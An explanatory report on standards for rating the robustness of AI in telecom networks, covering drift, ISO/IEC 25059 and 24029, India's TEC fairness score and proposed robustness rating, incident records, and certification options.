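# Standards for rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks

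## What robustness means for AI in telecom networks

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance when conditions differ from those it was built and tested for. It has become a practical concern in telecommunications because operators now use AI for essential network functions. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists traffic management, spectrum reuse, fault tolerance and beamforming (the steering of radio beams towards users). In 2024 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications, proposed a voluntary standard for rating the robustness of such systems (*MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*, 2024). Several international bodies are working on parts of the same problem. Their documents do not always use related terms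 in the same way, so it helps to define them using one example.

Suppose an operator wants to save electricity. Its sites have a basic layer of coverage plus extra carriers, which are additional blocks of spectrum with their own radio equipment, for busy hours. *Data-driven Energy Efficiency Modelling in Large-scale Networks* (2024) describes the usual way to save power, in which a lightly loaded booster cell hands its users over to other cells and switches off. A forecasting model makes this decision an hour ahead, switching the carrier off if it predicts a load below, say, 20% of capacity. The model was trained on ordinary weeks, in which load falls at night, rises in the morning and peaks late in the evening. Then 40,000 people arrive for a music festival in fields where the training data showed only light load.

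Festivals are common. *Joint User Mobility and Traffic Characterization in Temporary Crowded Events* (2019) counts 272 music festivals in Portugal in 2017. *ARENA* (2020), a study of football matches, reports that operators know when such a surge in traffic is coming but still fail to adapt in time, partly because the load depends on the kind of event: concerts bring live video streaming, while football brings a burst of data during the breaks. Telling a model only that an event is scheduled would therefore be of limited help.

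Testing this model requires deciding what should stay stable and what the model should withstand, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". An operator might sensibly accept a worse average forecast error, the obvious quantity to hold stable, in exchange for fewer underestimates. A forecast that is too high wastes an hour of electricity, whereas one that is too low removes capacity just as thousands of people start using their phones. A crowd is also only one of several conditions the model might need to withstand.

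### Input shift and concept drift

Write x for the data that the model receives and y for the load that it should predict. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

The factor P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes which loads follow from a given input. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) uses these two factors to define input shift and concept drift. Input shift is a change in P(x) from the training data while P(y|x) stays fixed. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. The two can occur together.

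Suppose the inputs include the number of phones attached to each cell. On the festival afternoon, that number rises to values that hardly ever occurred in training. This is input shift, because the relation between the number of phones and the next hour's traffic stays the same. If the model goes wrong, it is because it learned that relation on quiet cells and now has to extrapolate to a range where it had few examples.

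Now take the phone counts away and let the model work from the hour, the weekday and the load on recent Saturdays. An hour before the gates open, all these inputs look as they always do, yet the correct answer has moved from perhaps 10% of capacity to 90%. For this model the festival is concept drift. With f standing for "there is a festival", the reason is visible in the algebra:

P(y|x) = P(y|x, f) × P(f|x) + P(y|x, no f) × P(no f|x)

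P(f|x), the probability of a festival given the model's inputs, was close to zero in the training weeks and is one this weekend. People at festivals and people at home use their phones as they always have, so only the weights on the two groups have changed. The same crowd is therefore input shift for one model and concept drift for another, depending on what the engineers chose to measure. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) lists special events among the causes of "concept drift or covariate shift" without assigning them to either, which seems right. It also lists infrastructure changes, which can cause lasting drift. If the operator builds a new mast beside the field, the old relation between phones and load per cell may never return.

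The operator's own actions can also shift a model's inputs. *Data-driven Energy Efficiency Modelling in Large-scale Networks* points out that shutting down carriers to save energy changes how load is distributed across cells, so a model trained on data from before the shutdowns will receive different data as soon as it is deployed.

Inconsistent terminology can mislead buyers. Input shift is also called covariate shift, data drift or feature drift. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) calls it "virtual" concept drift and reserves "real" concept drift for a change in P(y|x). A supplier that has tested only for changes in the inputs could therefore truthfully claim to have tested for concept drift.

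Generalization and robustness also need different tests. Testing a model on ordinary weeks held back from training measures only generalization, which Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, define as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution. They recommend a separate test on data from a shifted distribution, and another on data with small corruptions, such as noise in a load counter. For the festival model, the shifted data could come from earlier festivals or from simulation, and an evaluator could run the test before the model goes into service.

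Concept drift is harder to test in advance, because the evaluator needs correct answers from the new situation. Monitoring the inputs does not always detect it either. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* applies a statistical check, the Page-Hinkley test, to the stream of incoming data. Such a check can raise an alarm when P(x) changes, but in the version of the model without phone counts, P(x) has not changed. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) instead tests whether the forecast losses, which measure the gap between forecast and actual load, have left the normal distribution they follow in steady times. This test detects the festival with or without phone counts, but only after the first bad forecasts, because the loss can be calculated only once the actual load is known.

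Averages can also hide the problem. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* notes that drift may affect particular cells while the network-wide distribution looks stable. A network-wide error figure for the festival weekend might therefore look normal.

*Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors* (2025) tested a fault detector during a football match at a stadium that holds more than 80,000 spectators. The detector's prediction model had not been trained on data from that area. Cell utilisation shifted sharply, but a crowd is not a network fault, so the detector should not raise an alarm. It raised none in any of the 204 surrounding cells between 3 pm and midnight. According to the paper, this is because the model calibrates its predictions on neighbouring cells, which the crowd affects in the same way. The result is encouraging,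 but it covers only one match, and a detector that never raised alarms would also have passed. A fuller trial would include a real fault while the crowd was present.

### Attackers, integrity and reliability

Tamponi and colleagues distinguish natural robustness, against changes that arise spontaneously where the system operates, from adversarial robustness, against inputs constructed to mislead it. The festival story concerns natural robustness, because nobody in it means any harm. An attacker, unlike a festival crowd, looks for the model's weak spots, so good results on ten past festivals are weak evidence about how the model would handle an attack. The distinction also has legal consequences. Agarwal and Nene argue that India's existing rules focus on cybersecurity and data breaches and so miss failures that no attacker caused, such as a model whose performance decays or a spam filter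 that blocks legitimate messages.

Integrity means that data, model and software have not been altered without authority. An attack on the inputs can leave integrity intact. For example, an attacker could place several hundred phones in the field and silence them just before each forecast, so that the model receives accurate but misleading measurements. If the attacker instead breaks into the management system and rewrites the load counters, or replaces the model file, that violates integrity. With false counters, even a highly robust model could switch off carriers above a full field, because it would forecast correctly from the wrong numbers. Testing the model on more festival data would not expose this weakness. Testers need to check who can write to the counters, whether the model in service is the one the operator approved, and whether staff or software notice when testers deliberately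 tamper with either.

Telecom engineers also use "integrity" in another sense. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) reports that 3GPP's grouping of network indicators includes integrity as a category of service performance, alongside availability, accessibility, retainability and mobility. The survey covers predictions of capacity, latency, coverage and reliability, all of which fall under integrity in this sense. From here on, "integrity" means only freedom from unauthorised alteration.

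Reliability is the ability to perform as required over a stated period, and it covers how often the system fails and how fast it recovers. Suppose the forecasting server hangs at six in the evening while its last command to switch off carriers is still in force. The carriers stay off until somebody restarts the server, even though the data are sound, nobody has attacked the system, and the last forecast may have been correct when the server issued it. Measuring reliability requires running the system for a long time, counting the failures and timing the recoveries. A draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) likewise distinguishes testing, which compares an output with the expected output, from reliability, which is a time-based prediction that rests on test results and failure logs. Two systems with identical forecast errors can differ widely in reliability if one stops for a minute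 a year and the other for an hour a week.

### The place of robustness in ISO/IEC 25059

The main international standard on AI quality, ISO/IEC 25059, treats robustness as part of reliability, though the two look like separate properties in the festival case. The standard sets out characteristics for specifying and evaluating the quality of an AI system. ISO (2023) published the first edition in June 2023, and voting on the draft of a second closed in March 2026. That draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), divides reliability into faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. Of these, only robustness was added for AI. The draft lists integrity under security, with confidentiality and authenticity.

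In the draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC (2022) already called robustness "a new sub-characteristic of reliability". The circumstances that a robust system should withstand included unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference, and harsh environmental conditions. The draft explained the environmental conditions as "encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability", so it treated robustness and reliability as parts of each other. The formal definition has changed a little between the drafts, from maintaining the "level of performance" under any circumstances to maintaining the "level of functional correctness", meaning correct results with the precision needed. Under the later wording, a correct forecast that arrives too late is not a failure of robustness, since the standard covers time behaviour under a separate heading.

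Other texts list robustness alongside other properties, without placing one above the rest. Brown and colleagues list "resiliency, robustness, and reliability" as things to measure. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as Tamponi and colleagues summarise it, requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, but does not group them under reliability. India's telecom regulator, TRAI, published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026 and invited comments until 27 November, according to The Tribune's *TRAI issues draft guidelines on responsible AI use in telecom networks* (2026). Under the draft, operators would assess new systems for accuracy, robustness, fairness, explainability and resilience against changes in model behaviour, according to Barik's *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents*.

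Treating robustness as part of reliability changes what a rating measures. Suppose a scheme follows ISO/IEC 25059 and gives the five parts of reliability equal weight (the weights are invented for illustration). A forecasting system that never crashes scores 100 on four of them, but its forecasts fail at every festival, so it scores 20 on robustness. Its reliability grade is 84, which most buyers would consider good. A scheme that rates the two properties separately would publish 100 for reliability and 20 for robustness. A scheme can also make the opposite mistake of grading them separately but leaving robustness inside reliability, which counts it twice. Security raises a similar problem, because a robustness rating that follows ISO/IEC 25059 would cover adversarial inputs but not tampering with the model file.

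The phrase "under any circumstances" also needs narrowing, since no system could meet it. ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft from the 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, does this by distinguishing rare events inside the intended domain of use from conditions outside it. The telecom equivalent is a statement of operating conditions, which gives the range of sites, traffic, equipment and radio environments in which a supplier claims the system works. Whether the festival is a rare event within the claim or falls outside it depends on that statement. The statement might have to be long, because Thakur and Hasnie, in *AI-Native 6G RAN in Practice*, describe differences between laboratory and live network in propagation, traffic, devices, carrier frequencies and hardware imperfections. They cite an August 2026 trial of an AI scheduler by SoftBank and Ericsson that covered robustness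 among other things. The results came from the vendors and from a single commercial network, so they support little beyond a claim about that network.

### The bodies and their documents

ISO/IEC 25059 and the 24029 series come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence of ISO and IEC, which write international standards across industries. Neither is specific to telecoms. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers security among other topics. TelecomLead's *Telecom news* reports a recent ETSI specification, TS 104 033, with security requirements for the computing platforms that run AI. ITU-T, the standardisation arm of the United Nations agency for telecommunications, works on the architecture of future networks, among other things. ITU's *Proof of concept* comes from its Focus Group on AI Native for Telecommunication Networks.

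3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Its work on AI includes life-cycle management, the procedures for selecting, monitoring, switching and withdrawing a model. The O-RAN Alliance specifies open interfaces within the radio access network so that operators can combine equipment and software from different suppliers. The energy-saving model in the festival example could run as an application on the kind of controller the O-RAN Alliance specifies.

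TEC has adopted 142 3GPP specifications on security assurance as national standards, according to TSDSI (2026), the Indian standards organisation that transposed them. Draft rules from the Department of Telecommunications (DoT, 2025) name TEC as one of two authorities for telecom standards and conformity assessment, which means checking a product against a standard.

These bodies' documents carry different weight. A technical report surveys a subject and sets no requirements, so a product can neither pass nor fail it. The first part of the 24029 series is a technical report, and Tamponi and colleagues consider it too generic to guide a supplier. A standard fixes terms, methods or requirements by agreement, and is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. India's draft rules would make notified equipment standards binding. Mondaq's *New telecommunications standards and certification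 regime* explains that makers, importers and sellers would have to comply before putting equipment on sale. TEC's robustness proposal is not binding.

A rating is a published grade or number that a fixed rule derives from test results. A certificate is a statement that a product meets a standard. Two forecasting systems that meet the same standard could hold the same certificate but earn very different ratings if one performs far better during the festival. A certificate's worth also depends partly on who checked the product. TEC's earlier standard on the fairness of AI systems allows either the developer or an external auditor to do the check, as News18's *AI Systems Can Now be Rated, Assessed for Fairness* describes.

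Standards bodies emphasise four approaches to robustness, and several bodies combine them. The first is to publish ratings that buyers and regulators can use to compare systems. The second is to measure how far a model's performance falls when testers change its inputs in specified ways. The third is to protect the integrity of the data, the model and the software by preventing attackers from altering them and checking for alterations. The fourth is to monitor the model in service, since tests are not expected to cover every condition, and to switch to a conventional method or human control when the model is no longer fit for use.

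## India's proposal for a published robustness rating

Operators buy most of the AI in Indian telecom networks rather than build it. It comes as part of radio equipment, fault-prediction software and spam filters, as Legal 500's *Board-Approved Algorithms* (2026) explains. Suppose three suppliers each offer an energy-saving forecaster like the one in the festival example, and each can show a low average error in ordinary weeks. Unless the operator runs its own tests, it won't learn which forecaster fails when a crowd gathers until that happens on its network. Every other operator faces the same choice and would have to repeat the tests.

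A published rating would save much of this work. If ten suppliers each sell a forecaster to four operators, forty acceptance tests could shrink to ten, plus whatever checks each operator needs for its own sites. Small buyers would gain most. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) make this case for fairness ratings in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, arguing that many organisations that deploy AI lack the resources or knowledge to test it and have little reason to accept a developer's claims untested. The need has grown since then. Barik reports that TRAI's draft guidelines of October 2026 would make operators answerable for the AI systems they buy as well as those they build. Operators would also have to examine a system's limitations and the quality of its training data before buying it, according to Financial Express' *TRAI proposes board-level AI oversight for telcos*, and a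 rating would give them initial evidence for that review.

Ratings could also change what suppliers build. Collecting data from past festivals costs money, and if buyers cannot see the resulting improvement, a cheaper rival with the same average error wins the contract. Once a rating shows buyers the difference, the better product can command a higher price. A pass-or-fail certificate has a weaker effect, since a supplier that has passed gains nothing by improving further. This argument rests on incentives, and there is little evidence yet on whether suppliers respond to them. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes TEC's existing fairness standard two years after its publication but gives no figures on how many suppliers have used it or what they changed.

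NASSCOM-DSCI (2022), a joint comment to TRAI from the software industry's association and the Data Security Council of India, argued that AI systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots are "not comparable" because developers build them for specific domains. The comment concerned the legal definition of AI, but the argument also applies to ratings. If a spam filter and a load forecaster both score 80, the scores don't show which is more robust. An operator choosing a load forecaster only needs to compare load forecasters with each other, and a rating allows this if TEC fixes the tests and operating conditions for each application. TEC would then have to write many test specifications instead of one.

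### TEC's fairness standard and its score

TEC has already built a scheme for rating the fairness of AI. A fair system, roughly, gives similar results to different groups of people, such as men and women applying for a loan. TEC released a draft of the standard on 27 December 2022 and the final version, TEC 57050:2023, the next year. According to Moneycontrol's *What DoT's draft standards for measuring fairness of AI say*, TEC expected developers, outside auditors, companies bidding for contracts, regulators and small firms to use it.

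The assessment has three steps, which Agarwal and colleagues set out in their 2025 paper:

1. The assessor works through a questionnaire on possible sources of bias in the data, the model and the setting where the system will run. The answers place the system at high, medium or low risk. That level helps determine what test data the assessor needs, how varied the data must be and how much bias is acceptable.
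2. The assessor chooses metrics that suit the use and sets a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system in several scenarios and compares the results across groups.

The standard also condenses the metrics into two numbers, the Bias Index and the Fairness Score. Both come from the 2022 paper, whose first author, Avinash Agarwal, works at TEC. Each protected attribute, such as gender or race, gets its own Bias Index:

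BI_i = √[ Σ_j (M_ij − M′_j)² / n ]

Here M_ij is the value of metric j for attribute i, M′_j is the value that a perfectly fair system would have, and n is the number of metrics. The ideal value is 0 for a metric that measures a difference between groups and 1 for a metric that measures a ratio. The Fairness Score then combines the indexes of all m attributes:

FS = 1 − √[ Σ_i BI_i² / m ]

A perfectly fair system scores 1. The formula squares the deviations, so one large bias lowers the score more than several small ones with the same total.

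Agarwal and colleagues tested the score on data from the 1994 US census, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the training data, about 30% of men and 11% of women earned that much, which gives a difference of −0.19 and a ratio of 0.36. Three further metrics describe the trained model's output: the gap between the groups in the true positive rate (the share of high earners whom the model identifies), the gap in the false positive rate, and the average of those two gaps. Across all five metrics, the Bias Index was 0.31 for gender, 0.19 for race and 0.49 for marital status, and the Fairness Score was 0.65. The researchers count scores of 0.9 and above as fair, so this model failed. When they rebalanced the data for marital status and trained a new model, the score rose to 0.89.

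Their results on German credit data expose a weakness in the score. The researchers again trained one model on the original data and another on data they had balanced, this time for sex.

| Metric | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in favourable outcomes, training data (ideal 0) | −0.085 | 0.000 |
| Ratio of favourable outcomes, training data (ideal 1) | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Gap in true positive rate, model output (ideal 0) | 0.068 | −0.089 |
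| Gap in false positive rate, model output (ideal 0) | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Size of the average of the two gaps (ideal 0) | 0.101 | 0.039 |
| Fairness Score from all five metrics | 0.896 | 0.914 |
| Fairness Score from the three output metrics | 0.896 | 0.888 |

The five-metric scores come from the paper, and the bottom row applies the paper's formula to the output metrics alone. Balancing the data made the two training-data metrics perfect by construction, which lifted the overall score above 0.9. But the model's decisions did not become fairer overall, since the gap in false positives widened and the output score fell. Averaging the two gaps hid part of this, because in the balanced version they have opposite signs and partly cancel.

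This matters because developers may withhold their training data. Under the paper's certification procedure, the assessor then skips the training-data metrics and the certificate records the omission. The same balanced credit model would pass with 0.914 if its developer shared the data and fail with 0.888 if it did not. The differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error, so some may be due to chance. The researchers also do not apply the 0.9 threshold strictly. They find no significant gender bias in a health insurance dataset that scores 0.888, yet they call the original German data biased at 0.896.

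The score has still spread beyond TEC. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), an ITU-T study group lists the Fairness Score and the Bias Index in its draft recommendation on the quality of conversational AI. The paper also describes the checklist, step-by-step test methods and report template in TEC's standard. These may do more than the formula to make scores comparable, since assessors who test differently will get different numbers from the same formula.

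### What carries over to robustness

The risk assessment could be used for robustness almost unchanged. An assessor can consider what happens when a model fails, and require harder tests for a model that could block emergency calls than for one that can only waste electricity. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend periodic recertification, because a system that keeps learning can acquire new biases. A robustness rating would need recertification even for a model that never changes, because changes in the surrounding network can affect how well the model works.

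A robustness test compares performance across conditions instead of groups of people. The 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues at TEC already lists geography, device type and the make of network components as factors that could lead to unfair treatment in a 6G network. A robustness test could vary the same factors and add crowds, storms and failed sensors. Nobody can list every condition that a network might meet, though an assessor can usually draw up a complete list of protected attributes for a given use.

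This leaves room for manipulation. The 2022 fairness paper warns that somebody could choose the privileged and unprivileged groups to get a favourable result. If an assessor labelled women as the privileged group in the census data, the ratio of 0.36 would become 2.78, and the Bias Index for gender would rise from 0.31 to 0.81 with no change in the data or the model. A supplier that picks its own robustness tests has even more freedom, because it could leave out festivals. TEC, rather than the supplier, therefore needs to fix the list of tests if ratings are to be comparable.

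The metrics need the most work. Fairness metrics have an ideal value of 0 or 1 whatever the task, but forecast errors, dropped calls and missed faults have no common scale. One solution is to divide a model's performance in unusual conditions by its performance in ordinary ones, so that 1 means no loss. Suppose forecaster A makes the right decision about a carrier in 98% of ordinary hours and 78% of festival hours, while forecaster B does so in 70% and 63%. B gets the higher score, 0.90 to A's 0.80, even though A is better in both conditions. A rating based on these ratios would also have to include absolute performance or require a minimum level of it.

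The formula would also need to change, because it treats deviations in both directions alike. That suits fairness, since favouring women over men is as much a bias as the reverse, but for robustness only losses should count. A forecaster should not be penalised for doing better in school holidays than in ordinary weeks, so a robustness version would set any improvement to zero before squaring. Even then, TEC would have to decide how far a good result in one condition may offset a bad one in another.

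Testing robustness takes more work than testing fairness. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers set aside a random 15% of each dataset for testing. That is enough for fairness, because both groups appear in the test data. But a random sample of ordinary weeks doesn't include unusual conditions such as a festival, so somebody has to collect or simulate them. Operators hold most of the records needed to do this.

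The fairness standard also focuses on tabular data and on supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. The load forecaster fits both criteria because it learns from rows of counters and the loads that followed. TEC would have less of its own work to build on for a beam-steering system that learns by trial and error.

### The robustness project so far

Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time* describes an early plan, though this undated summary on an aggregator site is a weak source. TEC would first report on the expected uses of AI in telecoms, the metrics for robustness and the role of government, and then consult industry. Firms might certify themselves and publish ratings on measures such as how long they take to restore a system after an outage. Recovery time is a measure of reliability, so grading it separately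 would help buyers more than including it in a robustness rating.

In May 2024, Niraj Verma, a senior official in the Department of Telecommunications, told a meeting at the ITU in Geneva that TEC was working on a standard for assessing and rating robustness, according to Orissa Diary's *India participates in ITU’s WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event*. *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* (Suraksha P, 2024) reported the proposal on 29 November, and TEC took comments until 15 December 2024.

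No final text of TEC's robustness standard appears to be public as of November 2026. An April notice in the Gazette of India (2026) lists two new TEC standards, one on records of AI incidents and the other a test guide for microducts. TRAI's draft guidelines call for robustness assessments, but Legal 500's account of them mentions only TEC's standards for fairness and incidents. If TRAI adopts the guidelines before TEC finishes its robustness standard, each operator will have to choose its own method, and the results will be hard to compare.

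AIShield, a Bosch-owned start-up that sells security testing for AI, has made a detailed proposal for a telecom robustness standard. Govindarajulu and Dash (2024) submitted it as *AIShield Information for NIST* in February 2024, after NIST, the US standards institute, asked for information on evaluating AI. Much of the submission answers questions about robustness in telecom networks, but Govindarajulu and Dash do not say where those questions came from.

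The proposed evaluation has two stages. Before deployment, testers establish the limits of the system's performance and set thresholds, and the system must meet the criteria for success. During operation, software continuously compares the incoming data and the model's performance with those thresholds, and triggers alerts or a fallback when either crosses one. This design would suit a rating well, because a rating describes the system on the day of the test, and the thresholds could define when the rating lapses. If the festival forecaster earned its grade on cells with up to 2,000 phones, an alert above 2,000 would show the operator that the grade no longer applies.

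The submission also contains a table of metrics covering accuracy and forecast error, response time, resistance to several kinds of attack, drift in the data and the model, and fairness. Several of these measure something other than robustness. Govindarajulu and Dash set no thresholds and give no rule for turning the metrics into a grade because, they argue, the right choice depends on the system. The table would therefore help with TEC's step of choosing metrics, but it is not yet a rating scheme.

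The self-assessment checklist runs from planning to operation. Its questions include whether the developer has looked for outliers in the data, has prepared a safe mode for attacks and declining performance, and evaluates the model again when new data comes in. These questions are easy to answer, but they do not separate good suppliers from mediocre ones, because a developer that tried its safe mode once can tick the same box as one that tries it every week.

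Govindarajulu and Dash also want the standard to encourage advanced testing tools and require outside auditing and certification. Their employer sells a platform for assessing AI models, so it would profit from both. They could still be right about outside auditing, which Agarwal and colleagues had argued for two years earlier in a paper that promotes no product.

### Checking a rating against incident records

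A robustness rating is useful only if low-rated systems fail more often in unusual conditions than high-rated ones. Tests alone cannot establish this, because the rating is itself based on test results. TEC's new incident standard, TEC 57090:2025, could help supply the missing evidence. It sets out a schema (the fields each record contains) and a taxonomy (the categories of incident) for a database of AI incidents in telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure.

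TEC released the standard in December 2025. Bansal (2025), in *India’s Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*, says it addresses a gap in how organisations record failures and harms that AI causes. According to Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom*, Syed Tausif Abbas of TEC introduced it as a voluntary standard at the India AI Impact Summit 2026. The government notified it in the Gazette on 24 April. TRAI's draft would have operators use it or an equivalent classification.

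Such records could help correct a rating. Suppose load forecasters rated above 80 have run for a combined 400 years and caused 8 serious incidents, while those rated between 60 and 80 have run for a combined 200 years and caused 4. Both groups caused 0.02 incidents per year of service, so on this evidence the higher rating did not predict fewer incidents. The records might also show why. If 9 of the 12 incidents happened in crowds while the scheme mostly tested for new types of handset, TEC could add crowd tests or give them more weight.

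This works only if each record identifies the version of the model, its rating at the time and the cause of the failure. Failures of reliability or integrity should not count against a robustness rating.

The comparison also needs the number of systems that ran without trouble, which a database of incidents does not contain. TRAI's draft would fill this gap by requiring every operator to keep an inventory of its AI systems with their source, purpose and risk class. The incident records could be harder to obtain. Operators would grade incidents as critical, high, moderate or low, and Mint's *Trai proposes mandatory AI policies, incident reporting for telcos* reports that only critical and high-severity cases would go to TRAI. The rest would stay in each operator's own database.

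TEC would want those milder cases because serious ones are rare. Suppose the systems with a certain grade run for a combined 100 years without a serious incident. If such incidents occur independently at a constant rate of r per system per year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−100r), which is 5% when r is about 0.03. That record is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3 incidents per 100 years of operation. Telling two good grades apart by serious incidents alone could take many years.

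Incident records can be misleading even when there are plenty of them. An operator that monitors its network closely will record more incidents, which makes its suppliers look worse. Operators may also put their highest-rated systems in city centres, where more can go wrong. Comparing systems in the same application and at similar sites would reduce these distortions but not eliminate them.

### Who should assess the systems

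The early plan for firms to certify themselves has advantages. The developer has the model, the training data and the engineers who know its weak points. It can test every release without waiting for a laboratory or exposing trade secrets, and even a small firm can afford this. A voluntary scheme also gives TEC time to correct mistakes in a new standard before any law depends on it. COAI (2022), the association of India's mobile operators, made a similar argument about AI in general, telling TRAI that legislation would be premature and could stifle innovation, though it wanted policy to promote reliable and robust AI.

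Deutsche Telekom (2021), an operator, designed a robustness self-assessment with weighted questions. It includes a "Required Robustness Score", and how robust the model needs to be depends partly on the effects of its wrong decisions. However, an operator has less reason than a supplier to overrate its AI, because the operator suffers the resulting outages itself, while a supplier makes the sale and its customer suffers the outages. The example therefore supports self-assessment by operators more than self-certification by suppliers.

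Supporters of independent testing cite this conflict of interest. Agarwal and colleagues point to website security, where designated agencies already audit sites against an accepted list of common vulnerabilities. An outside robustness tester can also keep its festival data secret, so that no supplier can train a model to pass the test.

The usual objection is that outsiders cannot get the access they need. The 2022 paper suggests that the law could require developers to share their training data in some cases. Legal 500 expects tension with foreign suppliers over trade secrets and over audits of systems hosted outside India. The objection about access is weaker for robustness than for fairness, because a tester can run the model on new data and compare its output with what happened, without seeing the training data. Payment is a harder problem. If suppliers choose and pay their testers,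 a lenient laboratory will attract more business, so somebody would have to check the laboratories as well.

India could go further and add robustness to its mandatory testing and certification of telecom equipment, known as MTCTE. Under the draft rules of 2025, as described by Mondaq, recognised laboratories would test the equipment at the applicant's expense, and TEC or the National Centre for Communication Security would issue a certificate with limited validity. The government has since made final rules, which the April 2026 Gazette notice cites.

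The attraction of MTCTE is that no supplier could opt out. Under a voluntary scheme, a supplier whose forecaster fails during festivals can choose not to publish a rating. Defenders of a voluntary scheme can answer that if ratings are cheap and well known, buyers will assume an unrated product is weak, and operators can demand ratings in their tenders. That answer holds as long as the large operators do demand them, but if they buy on price, the weakest systems will stay unrated.

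MTCTE also fits AI models poorly. It works best for equipment that stays the same after the sale, whereas a supplier may retrain a forecasting model every month. Suppliers will put off updates, including those that would make the model more robust, if each retraining requires a new certificate, but otherwise the certificate will soon describe a model that is no longer in service. A laboratory cannot reproduce the traffic of every operator. TEC would still need to publish a grade alongside the certificate, because the certificate shows only that the product passed.

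Dividing systems by risk looks more workable than applying a single rule to all of them. Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* reports that TRAI has already taken this approach to AI, with self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter obligations for high-risk ones. Suppliers could then rate their own systems where a failure would do little harm, and independent laboratories could test the rest. However, TRAI's draft largely leaves operators to decide which systems are high-risk, so an operator could avoid an outside test by calling its system medium-risk. TEC could limit this by naming the applications that always need an independent test and by auditing a random sample of the self-certified ratings.

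TEC could measure how much self-certification inflates a rating before it commits itself. When TEC published its fairness draft, NASSCOM urged it to pilot the standard with TRAI and to set up a sandbox where companies could test AI products before launch, according to Moneycontrol. In a similar trial for robustness, suppliers and independent laboratories could rate the same twenty forecasters. If the two sets of ratings agreed closely, the case for compulsory outside testing would be much weaker.

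## Measuring a model's robustness with the ISO/IEC methods

If suppliers and laboratories gave the same twenty forecasters matching ratings, buyers would know that the test is repeatable, but not whether it measures robustness. For example, the earlier forecaster made the right decision in 98% of ordinary hours but only 78% of festival hours. If it scored 96% when testers added slight noise to the load counters, it would earn an A on the noise test but not on the festival test, under a scheme that gives an A for anything above 95%. Every assessor who ran the noise test would agree on the A, even though the network would still struggle during festivals.

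A grade is therefore only as good as the measurement behind it, and it leaves out detail. An operator with sound test results can read the festival figure directly and may not need a grade, but no operator can recover that figure from the grade alone. The engineers who have to improve the model need the detail even more.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main set of international documents on measuring a model's robustness. Its title covers only neural networks, but many of its statistical tests would work on any model, including a forecaster built from decision trees. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 standards for a European project on AI in vehicles, drones and 5G edge equipment. They chose the first two parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series as the project's reference for robustness, and they list both parts as optional under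 the EU's AI Act.

### Three families of methods

Part 1, a technical report from March 2021 (ISO, 2021), sorts the methods into three families. Statistical methods run the model on chosen datasets and calculate how well it performs. Formal methods prove mathematically that the model has some property for every input in a given range. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, and include field trials. A statistical test of the energy-saving forecaster could compare its errors in 500 recorded festival hours with its errors in ordinary hours. A formal test could try to prove that no input within a given range makes it switch a carrier off. An empirical test could run the forecaster at a real festival while engineers watch.

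According to ISO, each family of methods covers only some aspects of robustness, so evaluators usually combine them. Statistical tests are reproducible, but they cover only the cases in the data. Field trials include conditions that nobody thought to put in a dataset, but another team may not be able to reproduce the results.

The report also sets out a workflow in which testers state the robustness goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse and interpret the outcomes, and decide whether the system has met the goals. A goal such as "robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague, because a system could meet it for some unfamiliar inputs and fail it for others. A usable goal for the forecaster might be that, in cells with 500 to 5,000 phones, it underestimates the next hour's load by more than 10 points in fewer than 1% of hours.

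If the system misses its goals, testers return to an earlier step in the workflow, where they may change the metrics or plan new tests. This is sensible during development, but in a test for a public rating it would let a supplier keep changing the metric until the model passed. The assessor would therefore have to set the goals and metrics beforehand.

The result can depend on the choice of metric. Part 1 lists both the maximum error and the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose one forecaster is wrong by 5 points in each of 100 hours, and another is right in 99 hours and wrong by 50 points in the last. Both have a root mean square error of 5, but their maximum errors are 5 and 50. Only the second forecaster is likely to cause the network to switch off a carrier that thousands of people need.

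### Proving that a decision will not change

Part 2 is a full standard (ISO, 2023) and covers formal methods. Engineers describe the neural network as a mathematical function, state the requirement as a formula, and use software to check whether the function satisfies it. The software returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A catalogue entry lists an identical Indian edition of the standard, so TEC could cite Part 2 without writing its own text.

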